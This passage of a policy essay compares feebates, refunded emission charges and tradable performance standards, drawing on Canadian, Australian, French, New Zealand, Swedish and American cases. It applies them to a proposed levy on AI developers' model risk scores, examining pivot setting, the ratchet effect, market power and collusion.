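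The firms pay and receive the same amounts as under the refunded charge, because the standard equals the group's average, which was the charge's pivot point. A feebate with a rate of 10 and a pivot point of 0.4 would also produce these figures. Wang and colleagues show that firms make the same choices under a feebate and a tradable standard if the government sets the feebate's rate at the price at which credits would have traded.

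### Fixing the price or fixing the performance

The two schemes differ when the government misjudges what it costs to cut emissions. Firm A emitted 80 units before it bought its equipment. The table shows three possible costs for its cuts, assuming that any further cut by either firm costs 15 per unit and that neither firm can influence the credit price.

| Cost of Firm A's cuts | Average intensity under the feebate | Treasury's result under the feebate | Average intensity under the standard | Credit price |
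| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units at 4 each | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 to 15 |
| 20 units at 12 each | 0.5 | gains 200 | 0.4 | 12 to 15 |
| 40 units at 3 each | 0.3 | loses 200 | 0.4 | 3 |

If cuts turn out to be expensive, firms under the feebate pay the fee and keep polluting, while firms under the standard have to cut anyway. If cuts are cheap, the feebate produces more of them, but the standard doesn't, because nobody needs another credit once the firms meet it on average. The Niskanen Center's *Feebate programs* describes the response to improving technology as the main difference between a feebate and the credits that American carmakers trade.

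The better scheme depends partly on how the harm grows. If each extra unit does about the same harm, as with carbon dioxide, fixing the price makes sense because firms can cut more when cutting is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that switching from a tradable standard to a feebate would save about 60% of the expected cost of China's national carbon market and 20% of the cost of California's fuel standard. The saving is greatest where credit prices swing widely. But if harm rises steeply past some point, a standard is safer, because missing the target is worse than paying too much to meet it. This may be true of protecting AI models against theft, since security that almost keeps thieves out may be worth little.

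### No tax to pass and no rebates to fund

Supporters like tradable standards partly because legislators don't have to vote for a tax. State and national feebate proposals in the United States failed because too few politicians would support a fee on petrol cars. Yet the country has long had fuel-economy standards, which also make inefficient cars more expensive to sell.

The state also can't face a bill like France's 502 million euros of rebates in 2022, because buyers pay for the credits. It doesn't have to guess the right fee either, because trading sets the price. But it still has to choose the standard, and a poor choice makes credits too cheap or too expensive. The Hamilton Project's (2019) proposal for American heavy industry has a separate benchmark for each type of production process, so the government would have to make many such choices.

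Most schemes limit how far the price can move. Banking lets firms save credits for later years, which gives them a reason to cut early and keeps a temporary surplus from collapsing the price. A price ceiling lets a firm pay a fixed amount instead of finding a credit. A default payment for missing the standard has the same effect if it settles the firm's debt, because no firm will pay more for a credit than it would owe without one.

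A price floor is harder to arrange because firms receive their credits free. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring firms to sell these credits through a government auction that rejects bids below a minimum price and returns the proceeds to the firms. If the floor and ceiling were the same price, the scheme would be a feebate.

### Canada: cheap credits and a lower price path

Canada has 10 pricing systems for large industrial emitters, and most are tradable standards, according to the Government of Canada's *Driving effective carbon markets in Canada*. The federal system tightens its standards by 2% a year for most industries. A facility that misses its standard can hand in credits or pay the headline price. That price is 95 Canadian dollars per tonne for 2026, according to ICAP (2026), an international forum on emissions trading.

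In Alberta, which has had such a system since 2007, credits have sold for far less. Mondaq's *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU* reports prices as low as 20 dollars. Prices are low because there is a glut of credits. Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026) reports that facilities that missed their standards in 2025 had to cover 15.9 million tonnes of emissions, down from 20.1 million in 2023. They used 12.7 million credits, the most the rules allowed, while other facilities applied for 7.2 million new ones. About 60 million unused credits remain. At those rates, it would take around 11 years to use them up, even if outside projects earned no more offsets.

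The glut of credits weakens the incentive to cut emissions. A facility that can cover four-fifths of an extra tonne with 20-dollar credits and pays 95 dollars a tonne for the rest saves only about 35 dollars by avoiding that tonne.

Some of the surplus came from companies choosing which sites to include. Conventional oil and gas operators could join Alberta's scheme voluntarily, which exempted them from a federal fuel levy. When the levy ended in April 2025, many withdrew sites that would have owed credits and kept sites that earned them. Emissions covered by the scheme fell from 164.7 to 152.1 million tonnes that year, mostly because sites that were still emitting had left or reorganised. A voluntary AI scheme would have the same weakness, since developers that expected to buy credits would stay out.

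Critics also blame the standards themselves. Rivers (2026) argues in *One Federation, Many Prices* that the federal test for provincial systems is opaque and lets overly generous standards through. A witness complained to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development (2026) that some facilities' standards are confidential.

In May 2026 the federal and Alberta governments agreed on a lower price path. The headline price will reach 115 dollars in 2030 instead of 170, and according to EY (2026), standards will also tighten more slowly. In return, Alberta will set a minimum credit price of 60 dollars in 2030, rising to 110 dollars in 2040 (GLJ, *Canada's Carbon Pricing Reset*, 2026). CKOM (2026) reports that the federal government quietly adopted the same price path for the whole country, although it was more lenient than the federal government's own.

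The 60-dollar minimum could matter more than the headline price, since it is three times what some credits have sold for. But it won't take effect for four years, and banning cheap sales doesn't remove the surplus of credits. Credit prices fell further in August. In a study reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026), the Canadian Climate Institute expects the deal to have little effect.

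The agreement also weakens the claim that tradable standards put no public money at risk. The two governments plan to guarantee credit prices for carbon capture projects, so they would have to make up the difference if prices stayed low. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis has warned that taxpayers could bear more of the projects' financial risk (Brezden, 2026, *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers*).

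### Australia: credits for doing nothing new

Australia's Safeguard Mechanism covers facilities that emit more than 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Each facility's limit, called its baseline, is its production multiplied by a set emissions intensity, which usually falls by 4.9% a year. According to the Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights*, the 208 facilities emitted 132.8 million tonnes that year, 2.3% less than the year before. Their combined baselines fell faster, to 126.2 million tonnes, so total emissions exceeded them for the first time.

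Facilities can also meet the standard with offsets, which are credits from outside projects such as restoring forests or capturing gas from landfills. They handed in 10.8 million offsets and only 2.6 million of the scheme's own credits. Because four-fifths of the units came from outside the scheme, facilities did not have to meet the standard on average through their own cuts.

In August 2026 the scheme's own credits sold for 39.25 Australian dollars, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Australian environmental markets* (2026). The price ceiling is 87.72 dollars for 2026–27. The government enforces it by selling offsets from a reserve. The reserve held only 6 million units in June, less than half of what facilities handed in for 2024–25, so a severe shortage could exhaust it.

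Few of the scheme's own credits are traded. Facilities have earned about 15 million since the government reformed the scheme in 2023 and used about 4 million, so nearly three-quarters remain unused. CORE Markets' *ACCU Market Monthly Update* (2026) reports that trading reached a monthly record in February 2026, at just 290,000 credits. In such a thin market, one large sale can move the price, and a company planning an investment can't be sure of selling its credits later.

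A more serious objection is that some facilities earn credits without becoming cleaner. The best-known example is Prelude, Shell's floating gas plant. The Point, an outlet of the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the scheme, reports in *How the Safeguard Mechanism rewards fossil fuel companies for polluting more* (2026) that safety incidents left the plant running very inefficiently for a time, and that the regulator treated that period as normal when it set the plant's baseline. Once Prelude was running properly, it easily beat the baseline. Energy News Bulletin's *Spotlight shines on Shell's unwitting Safeguard Mechanism loophole* values its credits at more than 90 million dollars over two years.

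The Point also objects that a third of the credits for 2024–25 went to fossil fuel projects whose emissions had risen. That is weaker evidence, because the scheme rewards lower emissions intensity, and a mine that digs more coal can emit more in total while emitting less per tonne. The problem at Prelude was that the facility's standard was based on its own history. Australia is replacing facility-specific figures with industry averages by 2030. An AI scheme that measured each developer against its own past would similarly reward those that had once been careless.

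The government is reviewing the scheme, but most changes would not take effect until July 2030. The Productivity Commission's *Safeguard Mechanism review* (2026) supports keeping flexible ways to comply.

### American cars: a standard without a penalty

American fuel-economy rules require each carmaker's new cars to meet an average standard. A carmaker that beats the standard earns credits, which it can save or sell to a competitor. If it misses the standard and lacks the credits to cover the shortfall, it owes a penalty, which Wang and colleagues describe as a maximum price for credits.

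In July 2025 Congress cut that penalty to zero in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The standard remained law, but carmakers no longer had a financial reason under it to buy credits. Companies that had invested in efficient cars partly to sell credits lost that income, even though their cars were as efficient as before.

The American case shows how easily a government can disable a tradable standard, even though advocates present the absence of a tax as a political strength. Congress disabled the rule without having to repeal it or argue about how efficient cars should be. A government could also disable a refunded charge by setting its rate at zero. In both schemes, the firms that gain have a reason to defend the price. But under a tradable standard, a government can also lower the price less visibly, by issuing more credits or tightening the standard more slowly.

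### What an AI safeguard credit would certify

A carbon credit certifies that a facility emitted one tonne less than its standard allowed. An AI developer might earn one credit for each risk point its model scores below a required score, multiplied by how much people use the model. Suppose the required score is 50 and two developers' models, which are used equally, score 30 and 70. The first developer would earn 20 credits for each unit of use, and the second would have to buy them. Together, the two would meet the standard on average.

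A credit could instead certify a particular safeguard, such as protection against model theft. An auditor could check this more easily, but it is hard to see what the developer would be selling, because extra protection for its own model does not protect any other company's.

Developers that miss the standard would be the natural buyers of credits. The government could also let safety organisations buy credits and cancel them, which would leave fewer for developers and tighten the standard. It should be more careful about letting developers buy offsets from outside the scheme, for instance by paying for safety research at a university. The research might be valuable, but Australia's experience suggests that developers could rely on offsets instead of improving their own safeguards.

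Credits for AI safety would also need to expire quickly, because one developer's safe model in 2026 doesn't make another developer's model less dangerous in 2028. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up in the air, so a tonne avoided in 2024 still helps in 2030. Borrowing against future credits would be worse, because a developer could release a risky model now and go bankrupt before making up the shortfall. In Australia, only three facilities missed the 2026 deadline for covering their excess emissions, and the companies responsible were all in liquidation or administration.

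### Can one developer's safety make up for another's shortfall?

Trading assumes that an improvement at one firm makes up for a shortfall at another. This is true of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it comes from, but whether it is true of AI depends on how the harm happens.

Some risks add up across developers. Suppose each of two developers has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each year. If one lowers its chance to 1% and sells credits that allow the other to rise to 3%, the chance of at least one accident is still about 4%. If the accidents would be equally harmful, the trade doesn't increase the expected harm. The same is true of everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, if the developers have similar numbers of users.

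Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker can choose a model. If one model blocks 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack and another blocks 50%, an attacker will use the second. Suppose the first developer improves to 99.9% and sells the resulting credits to the second, which then leaves its model as it was. The attacker is no worse off. Thieves who would settle for any powerful model will likewise target the least protected one. Extra safety at the first developer still helps against people who can use only its model, but it can't fully make up for the weakness of the second.

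A government could deal with this by setting a minimum that every developer must meet for misuse and theft, with no option to buy credits, and allowing trade only in risks that add up. The market would then be much smaller, and if its credits expired each year, a small surplus could make them worthless and a small shortage could push their price to the ceiling. Wang and colleagues find that a feebate does better under those conditions, so a fixed fee and rebate would probably work better than credits for the risks that developers could safely trade.

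## Where to set the line between paying and being paid, and when to move it

An automatic rule like Sweden's sets the pivot point from the year's results, so charges and refunds always balance. With a published schedule like France's, someone has to set the pivot point in advance and decide when to move it.

The automatic rule suits a boiler owner, who pays the charge every year and can wait some months to learn how large the refund is, but a car buyer makes one purchase and needs to know the price beforehand. If France had calculated each year's rebate after the year ended, the rebate would have influenced few people's choice of car.

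### France's forecasts and its moving threshold

The French government meant its scheme to break even, but according to Conte and colleagues it never did. *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy*, an analysis by the International Council on Clean Transportation, gives a rough estimate that the state lost an average of 300 million euros a year in the first three years. After the government tightened the schedule several times, the scheme moved into surplus, reaching 375 million euros in 2018. The government raised the rebate for electric cars in its 2020 recovery plan, and spending on rebates passed 1 billion euros a year. The forecast for 2024 was a deficit of 604 million euros.

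Experience helped less than one might expect because, as Conte and colleagues point out, each change to the schedule affects new groups of buyers, who may respond quite differently from earlier ones, and carmakers keep changing what they sell. Politics also played a part. Monschauer and Kotin-Förster (2018), in *Bonus-Malus Vehicle Incentive System in France*, report that the ministries of ecology, economy and industry had to negotiate every new threshold.

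| Year | Fee starts at (grams of CO2 per km) | Emissions test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 161 | old |
| 2015 | 131 | old |
| 2018 | 120 | old |
| 2025 | 113 | new |
| 2026 | 108 | new |
| 2027 | 103 | new |

France switched to a new test procedure in 2020. The new test gives a higher emissions figure for the same car, so the fall from 161 to 108 grams understates how much stricter the threshold has become.

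Small shifts in the threshold can make a large difference to a buyer. In October 2025, French legislators de Courson, Bataille and colleagues (2025) proposed delaying the last two threshold reductions by two years in *Amendement n° I-590*, which lapsed. In their tables, the fee on a car that emits 150 grams is 3,119 euros when the threshold is 113 grams, 4,279 when it is 108 and 5,715 when it is 103. They complained of "stop and go" rules that left buyers and dealers waiting, and said the fee would apply to 77% of new cars sold in 2027.

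The legislators also objected that the fee now only raises revenue. While the state paid rebates, it could justify the threshold by the need to fund them. That justification ended when the rebates left the budget in 2025. Conte and colleagues report a forecast of 1 billion euros in fees for 2026.

### Why steps cost money

The early French losses were partly due to the steps in the schedule. In 2008 a car that emitted 121 grams earned a rebate of 200 euros and one that emitted 120 grams earned 700, but cutting another 19 grams did not raise the rebate further.

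Carmakers soon began designing cars to test just below each step. According to ICCT, the government had expected cleaner cars to increase its spending on rebates, but it had not expected this response. If a carmaker sold 100,000 cars a year at 121 grams and brought them down to 120, the state would pay an extra 50 million euros for almost no environmental benefit. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found the same behaviour in the United States, where carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment under a tax on inefficient cars.

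This trick earns very little under a straight-line schedule. Spreading the 500 euros evenly over 20 grams would make each gram worth 25 euros, whether the car started at 121 grams or at 110. France first made the steps smaller and then, in 2017, replaced them with a fee that changed with every gram between 126 and 190. According to ICCT, forecasting also became easier because the government could balance the budget by adjusting only the pivot and the slope.

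However, the French fee now rises more steeply at higher emissions. In the legislators' tables for the 113-gram threshold, cutting one gram saves 25 euros just above the threshold, about 200 euros at 150 grams and about 3,000 euros at 187. The schedule has no steps for carmakers to target, but it gives them far more reason to improve their dirtiest models than their average ones.

An AI levy that sorted models into low, medium and high risk would bring back the jumps in payment between bands. A developer whose model was just inside the high band would cut its risk score by the point or two needed to leave that band, but the levy would give a developer in the middle of a band no reason to reduce risk.

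### New Zealand's Clean Car Discount

New Zealand set its lines too generously, and a new government closed the scheme soon after the previous one had corrected them. Rebates for electric cars and plug-in hybrids began in July 2021. In April 2022, the scheme introduced fees for vehicles that emitted 192 grams or more and extended rebates to any vehicle that emitted 146 grams or less. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2023), the scheme was supposed to pay for itself over ten years, with a repayable government grant of about NZ$300 million to cover shortfalls in the meantime.

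| Total up to | Rebates (million NZ dollars) | Fees (million NZ dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2022 | 312 | 108 |
| 15 May 2023 | 406 | 160 |
| 30 November 2023 | 578 | 290 |
| Final accounts | 617 | 297 |

Fee revenue was as expected, but rebates exceeded the forecast. Electric cars rose from 1.8% of new registrations in January 2021 to 20.3% in December 2022. According to a briefing in the Ministry of Transport's *Proactive Release* (2023), the number of vehicles qualifying for rebates had reached the level officials had forecast for 2027. The scheme was only one cause, as petrol had also risen from about 2 to 3 dollars a litre and a new manufacturer had brought in a cheaper electric car.

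Officials also noticed the problem late, because slow processing of claims between August and October 2022 had made monthly spending look lower than it was. In January 2023 they warned that the grant could run out in February or March. New rates could not take effect until the middle of the year.

The government added another 100 million dollars and moved both thresholds on 1 July 2023. The New Zealand Gazette's *Amendment to Direction to New Zealand Transport Agency* (2023) set the new limit for rebates at 100 grams and the new starting point for fees at 150 grams. The fee on a new car that emitted 190 grams rose from nothing in June to 2,875 dollars in July. Car dealers complained in RNZ's *Clean car customers waiting on orders may lose rebate* (2023) that two months' notice was too short.

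The correction seems to have worked. From mid-May to the end of November, fees totalled about 130 million dollars and rebates about 172 million, a much smaller gap than before. The NZ Herald reports that fees had begun to exceed rebates towards the end.

By then New Zealand had a new coalition government, which ended the scheme on 31 December 2023. In a statement published as Scoop's *Government Ends ‘Ute Tax’*, it argued mainly that the fee was unfair to farmers and tradespeople, who had little choice but to buy utes (pickup trucks), and that taxpayers had paid for a scheme meant to fund itself. The transport agency's final accounts, NZTA's *The Clean Car Discount ended on 31 December 2023*, show that the scheme used 337 million dollars of government money, including administration.

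The complaint about cost was correct, though the July changes were already reducing the problem. Those changes strengthened the complaint about fairness, because the government closed the gap partly by charging more drivers and raising the charges. An automatic rule would have prevented the deficit, but farmers would still have had no cleaner ute to buy.

### When good results tighten the line

If the line follows a firm's performance, the firm may have a reason not to improve, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a firm can buy equipment for 25 million that would lower its payments by 10 million a year for five years. With a fixed line, the firm saves 50 million, so it buys the equipment. But if the regulator tightens the firm's line after one year to match its new performance, the firm saves only 10 million, so it doesn't buy the equipment.

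Swedish boilers provide some evidence, because local authorities set an emission limit for each boiler in addition to the national charge. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, studied the limits of 739 boilers between 1980 and 2012. Authorities revised limits more often for boilers subject to the charge, and more often still for those with emissions far below their limits. Among boilers already running when the charge began, emissions far below the limit also led to a larger tightening, with the difference equal to about a quarter of the average limit. Across all charged boilers, the size of the revisions showed no clear pattern.

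The study shows that regulators tighten limits for good performers, but it does not show that plants held back on cutting emissions as a result. The charge gave them a reason not to. In Ambec and Coria's model, a higher charge makes it more expensive for a firm to hide how cheaply it can cut emissions. Firms also reveal more if the regulator commits in advance to how it will respond.

Sweden's refund mostly avoids the problem because its pivot is the average of about 400 units, so one plant's improvement hardly moves it. The risk is greatest when the regulator compares each firm with its own past. That comparison can also reward poor performance, as it did for Australia's Prelude gas plant, which got an easy baseline because of a bad period.

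A firm sometimes wants stricter rules. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator that sets one standard for a whole industry after seeing what the firms have invented. A firm that is ahead may invent more to bring about a standard that is expensive for its rivals to meet. Puller's examples include Whirlpool, which developed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules.

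This counterweight to the ratchet effect is probably weaker in a feebate. Lowering the pivot by 10 grams costs the cleanest carmaker as much per car as the dirtiest, so the cleanest gains no advantage over its rivals. It would gain more by lobbying for a higher rate, which would raise both its own rebates and its rivals' fees.

### Timetables, moving averages and separate lines

A government can reduce the ratchet effect by fixing the pivot several years ahead, as France did with its thresholds for 2025 to 2027. Carmakers can then plan new models knowing that their progress in the meantime won't move the pivot. But the timetable also relies on a forecast, and if the pivot turns out too easy, as Norway's cap did, rebates grow. If technology improves more slowly than expected, the government will face demands for a delay. Buyers also have a reason to rush their purchases before each tightening.

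Another option is to set each year's pivot at the previous year's average. The pivot then follows the market without negotiation, but it is always a year behind. Suppose the rate is 50 euros per gram and the average new car improves by 5 grams a year. The pivot will be 5 grams too high, so the scheme will lose an average of 250 euros per car, or 250 million euros a year on a million cars. The government could subtract the expected 5 grams, but that again requires a forecast. The pivot also rises after a year in which average emissions rise, which lowers the fee on a high-emission car that has not changed.

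Setting separate pivots for different classes of product can make a scheme fairer to people who need, say, a large vehicle. It also gives manufacturers a reason to move their products into the class with the more lenient pivot. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. The European Union's standard for carmakers varies with weight, which makes it less strict for companies that produce heavier cars, according to MIT's *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2020). A carmaker can therefore loosen its target by making its cars heavier.

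In 2023, New Zealand's cabinet considered a separate line for utes. For a year, buyers of utes that emitted up to 218 grams of CO2 per kilometre would have paid no fee, which would have saved the buyer of a new 218-gram ute 4,485 dollars. The cabinet rejected the idea because it might have encouraged people to buy utes. This was the sounder choice for emissions, but the ministry acknowledged that few low-emission utes were available, and the next government used the same point to argue against the whole scheme.

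### A pivot for AI developers

These methods assume that performance changes slowly from year to year. An AI developer can replace its main model more than once a year and change the safeguards on an existing one in a day. Suppose a regulator scores ten developers' models in October, sets a pivot of 50 risk points for the following year, and makes the first payments in the spring after that. By then, 18 months after the scoring, developers may have withdrawn most of the models used to set the pivot.

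The error could be large in either direction. If new models had more dangerous abilities and scored 70 on average, most developers would pay, including some with better safeguards than before. If a new safeguard brought the average down to 30, most would receive money, and at 10 million per point the treasury would owe the ten developers a net 2 billion.

An automatic rule would work better. The regulator could publish the charge per point years in advance, then calculate the pivot from developers' scores during the year. It would need to weight each score by how long it applied. A developer whose model scored 60 for three months and 40 for nine would average 45 if its output stayed constant. Scoring everyone on a single day would reward developers for adding safeguards just before the test and removing them afterwards.

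Setting the pivot at the group's average would also work better when the test changes. Evaluators may have to replace AI tests often, and a new test might add 15 points to every model's score. If the regulator had published a pivot of 50, a developer at 40 would move to 55 and have to pay. If the pivot were the group's average, it would rise by 15 too, and nobody's net payment would change. If the new test raised some scores more than others, the regulator could run both tests on the same models before switching, so that developers knew how much of the change in their scores came from the test.

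Developers would have to wait for their final bill, as Swedish plants do. Quarterly estimates of the average would help them set money aside, though a small developer might still struggle with an unexpectedly large payment. An easier pivot for small developers would reduce that risk but would give larger ones a reason to put new models into small subsidiaries. An easier pivot for models that anyone can download would reward developers for publishing a model instead of keeping control of it.

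The ratchet effect could still return through other rules. Local authorities in Sweden tightened the limits for boilers that did well, and an AI regulator might make a new safeguard compulsory once one developer had shown that it worked. That developer would then lose its advantage under the levy, which would give it another reason, besides a smaller refund, to keep the method secret. The regulator could promise to wait, perhaps for a year, before requiring any safeguard it learned about through the levy, but that could be too long if the safeguard protects against a serious and immediate danger.

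## Do the incentives survive when only a few firms take part?

An AI levy might cover only five or ten frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Unlike a single Swedish boiler, the largest developer could change the group's average substantially. If it made its models safer, it would shrink the fund that pays its own refund.

### How a large share weakens the charge

With an output-based refund, a firm that makes 20% of the group's output gets 20% of the money. Call the charge per unit of emissions *t* and the firm's share of output *s*. If the firm prevents one unit, it saves *t* in charges. But the pot also shrinks by *t*, so the firm's refund falls by *s* × *t*. Its gain is therefore:

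*t* − (*s* × *t*) = *t* × (1 − *s*)

| Firm's share of output | Share of the charge it saves | Gain per unit prevented at a charge of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% (a Swedish plant producing 100 GWh) | 99.8% | 9.98 |
| 20% (one of five equal firms) | 80% | 8 |
| 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 50% (one of two equal firms) | 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

A firm alone in the scheme would get back everything it paid. As Fischer (2003) points out in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, the firm would have no incentive to cut emissions.

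Two plants, firms A and B, paid a refunded charge of 10 per unit of emissions, and each made half of the output. Firm A therefore gained only 5 for each unit it prevented. That still justified equipment costing 4 per unit. If the equipment had cost 6, firm A would have bought it under a plain tax at the same rate but not under the refunded charge.

The incentive depends on the owner's share rather than each plant's, because a company with ten plants collects ten refunds. Fischer puts the largest Swedish producer's share at roughly 2%, while Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that one owner once held 12%. With a charge of 40 kronor, even that owner would have kept an incentive of about 35 kronor.

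Firms' shares in Sweden are small because several industries pay into one pool. The separate pools that the forest industry asked for would make them larger. Even in the temporary pool that the Swedish agency proposed for about 30 recovery boilers, a company that owned six would face only about 80% of the charge if all the boilers were equal in size.

We can learn little about smaller groups from the Swedish evidence on technology, because the plants had tiny shares of the refund and a company with 40% might behave differently. Heimvik cites a 2015 study by Bonilla, Coria, Mohlin and Sterner, who argue that the refunded charge encouraged plants to adopt equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion. Coria and Mohlin showed in 2017 that a refund can speed up the spread of such equipment but doesn't clearly encourage more upgrades over time than a plain tax.

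When firms' output shares differ, the weaker incentive for large firms also wastes money. Suppose an AI levy charges 10 million per risk point, and one developer has 40% of the output and another has 5%. The larger developer gains 6 million for each point it cuts, so it rejects a safeguard that costs 7 million per point. The smaller one gains 9.5 million per point, so it buys a safeguard that costs 9 million per point. The same reduction would have cost 2 million less per point at the larger developer.

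Raising the charge strengthens the incentives, but a single rate can't equalize them when developers' shares differ. With five equal developers, a charge of 12.5 million would restore an incentive of 10 million for each. With unequal shares, the charge would have to be about 16.7 million to give the 40% developer the same incentive, and the 5% developer would then have an incentive of 15.8 million.

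Sterner and Höglund consider the incentive lost when firms have small shares of output minor compared with the uncertainty about the costs of pollution and of reducing it. That uncertainty is much greater for AI. A regulator that doesn't know whether a risk point should cost 5 million or 50 million need not worry much about losing a fifth of the incentive. The unequal treatment is more worrying, because the developer with the most output has the least reason to improve.

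### The reward for producing more

A large share also changes how much a firm gains by expanding. An extra unit of output earns the average refund, but it also spreads the pot over more units, including those the firm already makes. If the group emits *E* and produces *Q*, Sterner and Höglund's model gives the subsidy for each extra unit as:

*t* × (*E* / *Q*) × (1 − *s*)

Firm B makes half of the output, so the refund of 4 per unit is worth only 2 to it on each extra unit. In Sweden, according to Fischer, the subsidy was 10% or less of the running costs of generating energy.

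*Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, an analysis of several such schemes, finds that encouraging output usually makes a given target more expensive to reach. Firms have to buy equipment where a small cut in production would have been cheaper.

The subsidy can be useful if firms have enough market power to hold prices up, because such firms sell less than would be best for society and a pollution tax makes them sell even less. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, conclude that refunds are harmful when firms cannot influence prices. But if a few similar firms can influence prices, a tax with refunds can achieve the best possible outcome without outside money, provided that an extra unit of pollution does more harm than the firms' market power.

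For example, suppose each unit of a product causes $10 of pollution damage and the firms hold its price $4 above the cost of making it. A $10 tax would raise the price too far, so the government should refund $4 per unit, leaving a net charge of $6. If the firms held the price $12 above cost, the ideal policy would be a net subsidy of $2, and a pollution tax couldn't pay for that.

A full refund would be too large in the first case because it would leave similar firms with no net charge on output. Setting the right refund requires estimating how far prices exceed costs. The example also assumes that pollution always rises in step with output. If firms can quickly reduce their emissions in other ways, refunds may achieve only a second-best result, according to the earlier working paper *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes*.

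This argument for refunds would be weak for AI if developers were already keeping prices low to win users. It would be stronger for a developer with few serious competitors, although wider use of a dangerous model could increase total risk.

### Two companies that compete for customers

Fischer models two companies that sell the same product and decide how much to make. Fischer compares an output-based refund with a fixed rebate, whose rate per unit of output neither company can influence. At the same charge, both companies pollute more per unit under the refund, and together they produce more.

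A company with lower production costs wins a larger share of the market. The refund then weakens its incentive more than its rival's, so it pollutes more per unit even though cleaning up costs both companies the same. It therefore makes a net payment to the smaller company.

Doubling the charge solves the problem for two identical companies, but not for unequal ones. Fischer finds that, with unequal companies, a refunded charge leads to more output, more total emissions and higher clean-up costs than the fixed rebate, even when both reach the same average emissions per unit. The published version, Fischer's *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental policy revenues* (2011), also finds higher overall costs.

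The loss is a little smaller if companies choose their equipment before deciding how much to produce. Each of two identical companies then behaves as though it faced nine-sixteenths of the charge instead of half. A company that is cleaner than its rival gets a better net refund, which helps it take customers. AI developers might improve their safeguards for the same reason if the refund were large enough to affect their prices.

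The model holds the number of companies fixed, but a refund can attract new ones. Heimvik notes that the economist Cato has proposed combining refunds with a tax on entry licences to prevent too many firms from joining. A few new AI developers would strengthen the incentive by reducing each developer's share. The regulator would still need to control entry, as the Swedish agency does, because a company might join with a harmless AI model just to collect refunds.

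### Agreements to stay equally bad

A firm can't gain by improving if all its competitors improve by the same amount. Suppose five equal developers each score 40 risk points and could each remove 10 of them for 30 million, and the charge is 10 million per point. Before any of them improves, each pays 400 million and gets 400 million back.

If one developer improves, it pays 300 million and receives 380 million. After spending 30 million on the safeguard, it is 50 million better off, while each of the others loses 20 million. If all five improve, their charges and refunds still cancel out, so each spends 30 million and gains nothing from the levy. The public is safer, but the developers would have been better off agreeing not to improve.

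Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each developer would gain 50 million by breaking it. *Impossibility of collusion under N firm yardstick competition* (Fujimoto, 2012) argues that schemes that compare identical firms are not vulnerable to collusion. But AI developers are not identical, and they would face the same choice every year. If the regulator published their scores, developers could quickly see who had broken an agreement and stop cooperating with that company. They also have good reasons to discuss safety standards with each other, which could make an agreement to go slowly hard to detect.

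Even an agreement among some of the developers would weaken the incentive. If three of the five acted as one company, they would have 60% of the output and so only 40% of the incentive. A merger would have the same effect, even if nobody intended to weaken the levy. Owning part of a rival would also reduce a developer's incentive, since the owner would share in the rival's refund.

### Lobbying, secrecy and sabotage

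Each member of a small group also has more to gain or lose from the details of the formula. The five developers' pot is 2 billion, so a new definition of output that raised one developer's share from 20% to 22% would earn it 40 million a year and cost the other four an average of 10 million each. The owner of one of the 415 Swedish boilers has much less reason to pay for lobbying alone.

A single Swedish plant has little incentive to keep its abatement methods secret, but the incentive grows with a firm's share of output. Suppose an AI developer produces 40% of the output and shares a method that removes a total of 20 risk points from its rivals' models. At a levy of 10 million per point, the refund pot shrinks by 200 million and the developer's refund falls by 80 million. Sharing would be worthwhile only if rivals paid the developer at least 80 million for the method.

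A developer could also gain by making a rival look worse. Each point added to a rival's score raises the pot by 10 million, and a developer with a 40% share receives 4 million of that. Employers who pay staff by how they rank against each other have a similar problem, because an employee can move up by refusing to help a colleague or by spoiling the colleague's work.

An AI developer can look for ways around a rival's safeguards, whereas a boiler owner can hardly make someone else's boiler dirtier. The developer's search would help the public if the developer reported each weakness at once and the rival fixed it. But the developer would earn more by keeping the weakness secret until the regulator scored the rival's model. The regulator could reduce that temptation by paying for prompt private reports and giving the rival a short time to fix the weakness before its score changed.

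### Leaving a firm's own score out of the average

Regulators face a similar problem with monopolies. If a regulator bases a monopoly's price on the company's own costs, the company has little reason to reduce them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing the price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, so that each firm keeps the full benefit of its own savings. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, does something close to this when it pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

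A levy can use the same idea by comparing each developer only with the others:

net payment = *t* × (own score − the others' average score) × own output

The developer's own score no longer affects its pivot, so it gains the full charge for every risk point it removes. But the charges and rebates may no longer balance. Suppose each of four developers pays 1 million per risk point for every 1% of the group's output it produces.

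| Developer | Share of output | Score | Others' average | Ordinary refund (million) | Refund based on others (million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 30 | 50 | gains 480 | gains 800 |
| B | 20% | 40 | 42.5 | gains 40 | gains 50 |
| C | 20% | 50 | 40 | pays 160 | pays 200 |
| D | 20% | 60 | 37.5 | pays 360 | pays 450 |
| Treasury | | | | 0 | pays 200 |

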